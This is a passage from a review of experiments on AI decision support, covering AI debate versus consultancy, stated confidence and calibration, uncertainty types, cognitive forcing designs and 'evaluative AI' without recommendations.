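*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, judged a claim, took part in a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o and then judged the claim again. The AI could cite reference sources, and participants could ask it questions between rounds. The results cover 448 sessions of each kind.

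*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

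| Experiment | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

#### The COVID-19 claims

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people were about ten percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. The advantage was greatest for people with mainstream views, who reached 71% accuracy with debate and 56% with consultancy. The consultant talked them out of an initially correct judgment in 22.9% of their consultancies, while 8.6% of their debates ended with such a change. People with sceptical views reached 69% with debate and 64% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

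Consultancy is a weak competitor, however. An ordinary AI adviser defends the answer it considers most likely, and is right more often than a coin toss if it is any good. The results of the consultancies show what difference this could make. People ended up on the consultant's side in 84% of sessions when it was defending the right answer and 63% when it was defending the wrong one. If *a* is the share of sessions in which the consultant defends the right answer, then

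accuracy with a consultant = 0.84*a* + 0.37(1 − *a*)

Here 0.37 is the share of people who resisted a consultant defending the wrong answer. When *a* is 0.5, the formula gives an accuracy of about 60%, as in the experiment. Accuracy rises to 70%, the level people achieved with debate, when *a* is about 0.7. If people kept accepting the consultant's side at these rates, they would be correct 75% of the time with a single adviser that is right 80% of the time, which is better than they did with debate.

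Debate could still be useful, because people with a single adviser would accept most of its errors, and perhaps nobody knows how often the adviser is right. But the fact that debate outperforms consultancy does not show that it is better than the one-sided explanations people already get from AI systems.

#### The less familiar topics

Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement with debate than with consultancy, but the two groups started from different levels. Judging from the percentages, 38 of 92 people in the debate group chose the right statement at first, and 53 did after the debate. The consultancy group started ten percentage points higher, with 41 of 80. The debate group's initial score of 41% is worse than guessing between two options. If this was partly bad luck, the group would probably have improved on a second attempt without any help.

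The final scores are less impressive than the gains. If 92 people decided by tossing coins, there would be about a 9% chance that at least 53 of them were right. The final difference between debate and consultancy, 57.6% against 48.8%, is only slightly more than one standard error.

The other experiments in the paper provide better evidence that debates help. In two of them, people also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which is well above chance. The comparison with the 80 people who had a consultant still leaves some doubt about whether debate was the better method.

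Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions. Another group read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate. After correction for multiple tests, the later score did not differ significantly from chance (*p* = 1.0). The researchers base their claim on this group doing about as well as people tested on the question they had read about. But the confidence interval for that comparison runs from −15.0 to 13.3 percentage points, so it is consistent with either a large loss or full transfer.

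Combining people's judgements seemed to help. When the researchers took a vote within groups of people who had read debates, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. In the experiment where people talked to each other, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the conversation and 62.2% after.

AI judges did not benefit as consistently as people. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Anyone who wants to use another model as the judge would have to test that model first.

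### Why hearing both sides can help

The case for debate depends on the idea that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one. Someone defending a false answer eventually has to deny a fact, leave one out or make a faulty step, and an opponent can point this out, whereas someone attacking a true answer has no real error to find.

One of Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations concerned an integral that the AI had evaluated correctly. The argument for the answer worked through the calculation. The argument against it listed mistakes that someone could have made, such as applying a symmetry rule wrongly or forgetting a factor of one half, but identified no actual mistake. A reader who noticed this would have had some evidence that the answer was right.

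If the AI identifies the warbler as a chiffchaff but adds that its long wing tips count against this, the surveyor can check the wing tips in the photograph. A counterargument that lighting can be deceptive would help little, because it applies to almost any photograph.

Replies between the two sides may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which an AI judged solutions to programming problems. Adding a second consultant, which worked independently and defended its own solution, did not bring the benefit of a debate. With the smaller of two judge models, it made the results worse. People might respond differently, but this suggests that presenting two separate arguments is no substitute for having one side examine the other's argument.

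### When it fails

Arguments on both sides help only if the judge can tell which is stronger. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, an invented baseball statistic made the false side look as good as the true one. A true answer may be easier to defend when the judge is an expert who knows the statistics, but it has no such advantage when the judge can't check them.

Earlier studies of debate fit this explanation. As Carro and colleagues recount, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could draw on a text that the judge could not see, and so could supply facts that the judge lacked. Without this difference in information, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering the question directly. Short debates also failed to help people with reading-comprehension questions.

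A second danger is false balance. Two arguments of equal length can make an answer seem as likely to be wrong as right, even if the AI is usually right. *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment in which this may have happened. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, talked to a language model and then answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The model's own answer, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was right on three of each person's four questions.

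People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who began with a probability of 50% would have ended at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them. The researchers found no significant sign that the arguments reduced this movement more when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the effect looks more like general caution than better judgement.

That caution still had a benefit, because people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. However, the comparison was exploratory, and each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%, so people in both groups would have done at least as well by accepting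 its answer every time.

The false side of an argument may also be the more persuasive one. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start from a true belief and others from a false one, then had them discuss debates in small panels. When every judge was the same model, judges in the minority abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models. The instructions may have made some judges stubborn, so this is weak evidence about people.

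False balance becomes a bigger problem as AI systems improve. If an AI is right 95% of the time and always adds an argument against its answer, 19 of every 20 such arguments oppose a correct answer. A surveyor using it to assess 400 photographs would have to read 380 arguments against correct answers to benefit from the 20 against wrong ones. The AI could reduce that burden by arguing against its answer only when it finds a specific fault, but it would then have to recognise which of its objections are sound.

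## Stating how likely the advice is to be right

An AI that argues against every answer can make a near-certain identification look like a guess. It could instead state its *confidence*, the probability that its answer is right. A surveyor who reads "chiffchaff, 97%" can move on to the next photograph, but one who reads "chiffchaff, 55%" has reason to look again. Stating confidence is the most direct way to help users decide whether to follow advice, because that decision depends on how likely the advice is to be right. But a percentage doesn't give the surveyor any features to check on the bird, and it is reliable only to the extent that the AI's past percentages matched how often it was right.

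### Calibrated figures that do not help

Stated probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the answers turn out to be right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Checking this requires a large set of cases with known answers, grouped by the confidence the AI stated, so nobody can judge calibration from a single answer.

Calibration alone doesn't make the figures useful. Suppose two AIs each identify 100 warblers for a surveyor, and each gets 70 right. The first states 70% confidence for every bird. The second states 90% for 50 birds and gets 45 of them right, then states 50% for the other 50 and gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first AI's figure is only its overall accuracy, so it can't help the surveyor find the 30 errors.

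Suppose the surveyor alone would get 65% of the birds in either group right. With the first AI, the surveyor does best by accepting every answer, which gets 70 right. With the second, the surveyor can accept the 50 confident answers and identify the other 50 birds unaided. That gets 45 + 32.5 = 77.5 right on average, more than either the surveyor or the AI would alone.

Researchers use several measures to compare such advisers. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first AI scores 0.21 while the second scores 0.17. *AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first AI scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second scores 0.74. AUC does not measure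 calibration, so the second AI would score the same if it stated 99% and 98% instead of 90% and 50%.

Some real models resemble the first AI but are not calibrated. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when small language models, with three to nine billion parameters, are simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, they give a number close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

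### When to follow the AI

Under Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, a person should follow the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are. A confidence figure lets them apply this standard to a single case.

Let *a* be the AI's chance of being right on a case with two possible answers, and *h* the person's. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Provided that their errors are independent,

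*P*(AI is right | they disagree) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

The AI's chance of being right is above one half exactly when *a* is greater than *h*. Suppose the AI's answer is "chiffchaff, 60%" and an experienced surveyor, who gets 75% of similar birds right, thinks the bird is a willow warbler. The AI then has a 0.15 / 0.45 = 33% chance of being right, and the surveyor should ignore it. For a trainee who gets 55% of such birds right, the AI's chance is 0.27 / 0.49 = 55%, and the trainee should follow it. A fixed instruction such as "trust the AI above 70%" would therefore be wrong for one of them. Deciding by whether *a* is greater than *h* assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad.

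### Why the AI's figure is only half of the comparison

An early experiment tested what happens when people know how likely the AI is to be right but not how likely they are to be right themselves. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowd workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the AI's. Half of them also read how often the AI was right about similar people, for example eight times out of ten.

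When people were not shown the AI's confidence, they chose its prediction about equally often whatever that confidence was. When they were shown it, they chose the AI's prediction much more often if its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often if it was below 60%. The researchers call this improved *trust calibration*, meaning that people relied on the AI more in line with its chance of being right. This happened even when participants had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. But participants' final decisions were no more accurate.

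People alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. People were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think this is probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Following the AI was therefore the better choice on average, even when its confidence was as low as 55%. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so they had little to gain from following it more often.

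Another version of the experiment showed people a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction, instead of the confidence figure. They relied on the AI about equally at all levels of confidence, as if they had seen neither. Only nine people took part in this version, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that such a chart is a poor substitute for a probability.

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence outperformed both people working alone and the AI alone. However, every group that had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so those results can't show how much seeing the confidence contributed.

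### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Comparing the AI's chance of being right with the person's requires an estimate of each, but people's own confidence may be a poor guide to theirs. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) found in a small study that people's confidence in their answers was unrelated to their accuracy. It therefore estimated each person's chance of being right from that person's earlier decisions.

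The task was again to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, this time from five facts such as age and occupation. Each participant first judged 20 cases alone. A program worked out rules that would reproduce most of those decisions, such as "if the person has many years of education, predict a high income", and the participant could correct the rules. For each new case, the system found the ten most similar cases with known answers and checked whether the participant's rules would have got them right. The estimate was

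*h* = average over the ten cases of [*wᵢ* × *rᵢ* + (1 − *wᵢ*) × 0.5], with *wᵢ* = 2 / (2 + *dᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is 1 if the rules give the right answer for case *i* and 0 if they don't, and *dᵢ* measures how much case *i* differs from the new one. A case counts almost fully if it is very similar to the new one, and it counts less as the difference grows, until it contributes little more than a coin toss would.

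Suppose all ten cases are at a distance of 1, so each weight is two thirds. If the rules are right on eight of them, the estimate is (8 × 0.667 + 10 × 0.333 × 0.5) / 10 = 70%. If the AI is 60% confident, the person should keep their own answer. If the rules are right on only five, the estimate is 50% and the person should follow the AI.

Ma and colleagues tested their method with 30 people. In cases where either the person or the AI was right, but not both, the method picked the right one 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a rule of following the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%.

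The main experiment had 289 participants and an AI that was right on 14 of 20 cases.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| Recommendation, AI's confidence and the person's own estimated chance | 75.8% |

Showing the AI's confidence alone did not help. It made people agree with the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Adding the person's own estimated chance of being right raised accuracy by nearly four percentage points, but this gain was not statistically significant at the customary level (*p* = 0.078). Two other versions compared these two estimates to decide when, or whether, to show the recommendation. They scored 76.7% and 75.4%, and the first was significantly better than showing confidence alone (*p* = 0.027).

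Not everyone used the extra figure as intended. Of the 59 people who saw both probabilities, 19 said they followed whichever was higher, 15 ignored the figures, and 14 doubted that a system could estimate their ability. The method needs past cases with known answers and people who can put their reasoning into rules, which someone who recognises a warbler at a glance might struggle to do. Ma and colleagues also warn that an overestimate could give a doctor false confidence in a diagnosis.

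### Confident advice about loans and jobs

People respond to confidence figures, but they do not necessarily make better decisions as a result. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) analysed data from 242 people who had decided on loan or job applications with an AI's help. They report that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of people's accuracy. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8. For people who saw a general description of how the model worked, the probability of a correct decision rose from about 49% to 73%.

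However, the analysis covered only cases where the AI was right, so a decision was correct exactly when the person followed the AI. The result therefore shows that people follow confident advice more readily. It doesn't show that they became better at telling right advice from wrong, because Cau and Spano do not report whether high confidence also led people to accept more wrong advice.

This gap matters more because the researchers in the loan study balanced the cases so that the AI was right equally often with high and low confidence. The confidence figure therefore did not indicate whether the advice on those cases was correct. Someone who trusted the confident recommendations more would have gained when the AI was right and lost when it was wrong.

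Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, review earlier studies in which confidence figures or explanations sometimes improved trust calibration, sometimes increased over-reliance and sometimes had no effect. They suggest that differences in the tasks and in people's familiarity with them could explain the mixed results. That would fit the rule for when to follow the AI, since the same confidence figure is more useful to people who know things the AI doesn't.

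### Uncertainty from the world and from the model

An AI may have low confidence for different reasons. A photograph of a warbler may be so blurred that nobody could identify the bird. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from variation or missing information in the world, and more training examples would not remove it. Or the photograph may be clear but show a bird in juvenile plumage, which was rare in the AI's training data. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model.

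Low confidence should give an expert more reason to rely on their own judgement when it comes from the model's limits than when it comes from unclear data. A blurred photograph lowers the surveyor's chance of being right as well as the AI's, so there may be no better answer available. But a clear photograph of an unusual plumage that makes the AI unsure may be easy for a surveyor who has seen many young birds.

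Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people make this distinction. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured reliance as

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The AI's estimate was the midpoint of its range. Someone who starts at $200,000, receives advice centred on $300,000 and moves halfway, to $250,000, has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

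In the first experiment, 80 people learned that the width of the range came either from natural variation in house prices or from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Reliance fell as the range widened, but did not differ significantly between the two groups. People may have reacted more strongly to gaps in the AI's knowledge, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08).

In the second experiment, another 80 people saw either the range alone or the range with separate ratings for the two kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was about the same with the ratings (0.45) as without them (0.48). Among people who saw the ratings, the average weight of advice fell from 0.88 when both kinds of uncertainty were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. When both were very high, people ignored the advice in at least half of the responses. Again, the effects of the two kinds of uncertainty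 did not differ significantly.

This was not necessarily a mistake. People knew only four facts about each house, including its size and the average income in the area, and most had no special knowledge of house prices, so their own estimates were probably no better than the AI's, whatever the reason for its uncertainty. An estate agent might have good reason to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, but the study did not test professionals. It also measured how far people moved their estimates towards the advice, not whether those estimates became more accurate.

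Explaining why an AI is uncertain also had little effect on reliance in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues.

### Confidence expressed in words

Chatbots usually answer in prose without a percentage, so users have to guess from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users guess. They had GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice exam questions and a version of GPT-4o answer trivia questions. For each answer, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. Participants, who never saw this figure, read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

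The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. These readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on the exam questions. The models' outputs thus contained useful information about their likely errors, but most of it did not reach readers.

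In a second set of experiments, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. People's estimates followed the wording closely. Their estimates were also higher with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, than with short ones of 24 to 34 words, and were lowest when the model gave only the answer and how sure it was. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation.

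Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed their existing data, keeping only the responses in which the wording happened to match, such as when a participant read "I am not sure" and the model's confidence was low. In these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

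However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answer, even when they had good reason to doubt it. The experiments did not let participants look up the answer or ask an expert. Outside an experiment, a person with doubts could do either, and honest wording may help mainly by prompting them to do so.

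Telling a model to sound unsure can also make its explanation worse. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together, and the correct answer was that they then have the same velocity. When told to express doubt, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who wants the wording to reflect low confidence therefore has to make sure the model does not invent reasons for doubt.

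### How well calibrated the models of 2026 are

Anyone can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage, and several benchmarks now test how well these percentages match the model's accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required calculation or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and others were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

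Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), although it was one of Google's newest models in the test. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80% for nearly every answer. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its answers were more often right when its stated confidence was higher. On average it understated its accuracy. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak comparison.

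Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested later models on reading charts and tables from images.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Five of the six models had an average stated confidence close to their accuracy or somewhat below it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro overstated its accuracy by more than 13 percentage points. These averages can't show whether a model was less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's average would look just as good if it had stated 98% confidence in every answer.

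Five models from the table, along with GLM-5.3, also did a harder task in which they searched a folder of financial documents for the answer. They were right 83% to 89% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. On the questions that required the most linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez writes that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, though the paper's abstract makes the weaker claim that confidence "did not fully capture wrong answers". The accuracy figures are also uncertain, because a review of the automatic grading found that some of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grading was done.

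The two studies suggest that the best models can state useful probabilities for short, self-contained questions, but that users should not assume the same for long searches, because a model that is well calibrated on one kind of task may be badly calibrated on another.

Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published report on the model. The card lists calibration, along with truthfulness and non-deception, among the properties used to assess whether the model follows Anthropic's constitution, the company's guidelines for its models' behaviour. Calibration here means expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

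The second part of that definition can conflict with the rule for when to follow an AI. People without specialist knowledge score about 35% on exam questions like those used by Steyvers and colleagues. If a model has a 40% chance of being right on such a question, a person who must answer immediately does better with its guess than without it, provided the reply clearly includes the 40% figure. If the person has time to consult an expert, "I don't know" may be more useful.

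## Asking people to think before, or without, a recommendation

A model that replies "I don't know" leaves the person to work out the answer. A developer can get a similar effect when the model does have an answer by delaying it or never showing it. The reason to do this is that a visible recommendation lets people skip the explanation. A surveyor who sees "chiffchaff" above a note about the bird's legs can record the name without reading the note, even when the note would have exposed a mistake. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition quiz, people learned from the AI's unconfirmed explanations only when no recommendation came with them.

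*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, effortful thinking. The paper suggests that people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of its competence, and rarely analyse each explanation. Medicine has long used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements. Psychologists call such interruptions *cognitive forcing functions*, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted them to AI advice.

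### Making people think first

The analysis covered 199 crowd workers. For each photograph of a meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could notice the omission.

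Two ordinary designs showed the recommendation and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs were:

- On demand: the recommendation and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
- Update: the person decided alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change the decision.
- Wait: the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the recommendation and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

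The table pools the designs of each kind, because the researchers found no significant differences within either group.

| Result | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best removal and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
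| Best removal and replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong suggestion | – | 30% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, people using the ordinary designs picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI on the same meals. The clue in the explanation helped them little. The forcing designs raised the figure to 27%, which recovered less than half of the loss. They significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI in choosing the ingredient, but the reduction for the whole decision could be due to chance.

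Overall accuracy did not improve, apparently because forcing made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that the share of right ingredients fell from about 72% to 67% in those cases. At these rates, the gains when the AI is wrong would balance the losses when it is right if the AI were right about 79% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by between two and three percentage points. These are rough estimates, and people might respond differently to a better AI.

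The forcing designs had a modest effect on people's opinions. People rated them as more complex than the ordinary designs (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system, but neither difference was significant. However, people tended to do best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might choose badly. The delay can be a bigger drawback. A surveyor with 400 photographs would spend more than three hours waiting if each recommendation took 30 seconds to appear.

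Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who scored high and low on need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking). When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers. For the whole decision, high scorers improved significantly, from 2% to 11%, while low scorers went from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. But a significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other do not show that the two gains differ. High scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones, whereas low scorers rated both about the same.

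*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

Asking experts for an answer first can also make them too reluctant to change it. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier studies in which radiologists who first judged X-rays alone used an AI's advice less, even though the AI was more accurate.

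### An adviser that keeps its opinion to itself

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that forcing does not go far enough. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what you should do and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. Current AI advisers resemble Bluster, and Miller thinks a forcing design only makes Bluster pause before giving an opinion.

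Miller's alternative, called *evaluative AI*, normally makes no recommendation. It may narrow the options to a few likely ones, but the person decides which to examine. In Miller's example, a doctor must assign a skin lesion to one of seven categories, and the system highlights three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The two-sided explanations discussed earlier give evidence for and against the AI's answer, whereas here the evidence concerns a hypothesis the doctor chose.

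The proposal is based on research into how experts decide. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to reach a few plausible options and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A system that supplies such evidence on request would suit this approach.

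When Miller described the two friends, Bluster and Prudence, at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is poor evidence for the design, because the audience heard a flattering description of Prudence and made no decisions with either friend's help.

Miller recommends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. It would suit a surveyor with one possible national rarity better than a surveyor with 400 routine bird photographs. Miller concedes that the approach will probably take more mental effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

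### Experiments without a recommendation

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea with 302 people. Participants saw six facts about each of 12 houses and estimated how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. The evidence took the form of a weight for each fact *x* and each possible answer *h*:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so a positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses are in a good location, compared with 20% of the others. The ratio is 3, so a good location has a weight of about 1.1 in favour of a high price. If the three price levels are equally common, the AI's answer is the one with the highest total weight. Someone who sees the weights for all three answers can therefore work out the recommendation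 that the design is supposed to hide.

| What participants saw | Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| Evidence about the AI's answer, without the answer | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence about all three answers, no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

People who saw evidence about all three answers had the best Brier scores and took no longer than the others. The acceptance rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.6, compared with 0.3 for people who saw the recommendation, so the design seems to have done more than make people cautious. Showing the evidence without saying which answer it concerned worked badly. People had to guess which price the weights described, whereas in the nutrition quiz they could easily see which meal a fact favoured.

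The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which again favours caution. The new design lowered over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and raised under-reliance by about seven. The design would lead to fewer correct decisions if the AI were right more than about 76% of the time and people behaved the same way, even if everyone who avoided a wrong answer found the right one.

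Removing the recommendation also does not protect people from misleading evidence. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and the evidence against a high price was strong. Everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less favourable result. 375 people estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each individual, and the AI was right about 75% of the time. In the version closest to Miller's proposal, people had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against.

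| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. People who had to click buttons to see the evidence had the worst average score, and those who saw only the recommendation had the best, but with only four decisions per person, the differences in score could be due to chance. Time differed significantly between the bare recommendation and the three designs with evidence. Only 57 of the 91 people with buttons (63%) opened the evidence on both sides for all four individuals, so Miller's worry about people ignoring the evidence was justified.

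When people described how they had decided, those with buttons mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the individuals, while those who had no AI mentioned 3.1. Hiding the recommendation had not made them rely more on their own reading of the case. Le and colleagues had no group that saw only a recommendation, so their experiment can't show whether their design would have worked better than that.

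In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some explored evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, 48.5 seconds per decision, and people who saw only a recommendation took the least time, 28.9 seconds.

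Recommendations did change the kind of mistakes people made. The criterion in this study is how much evidence people needed before saying that a theme was present, not before accepting the AI's advice. All three designs with recommendations lowered it significantly compared with no AI, while exploring evidence without a recommendation did not. Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias", and it could be serious if it made a forensic analyst readier to name a suspect. But people working alone were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, and the largest reduction, 0.34, moved people closer to the neutral value of zero. This may have been an improvement for a task in which missing a theme is as bad as seeing one that isn't there.

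Crowd workers may have little use for evidence they can't interpret, so it is important to test professionals too. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide, under time limits, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians were right more often when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone did not significantly improve their decisions, but the results with and without the recommendation did not differ significantly either. Clinicians took no longer with either AI design than with no AI.

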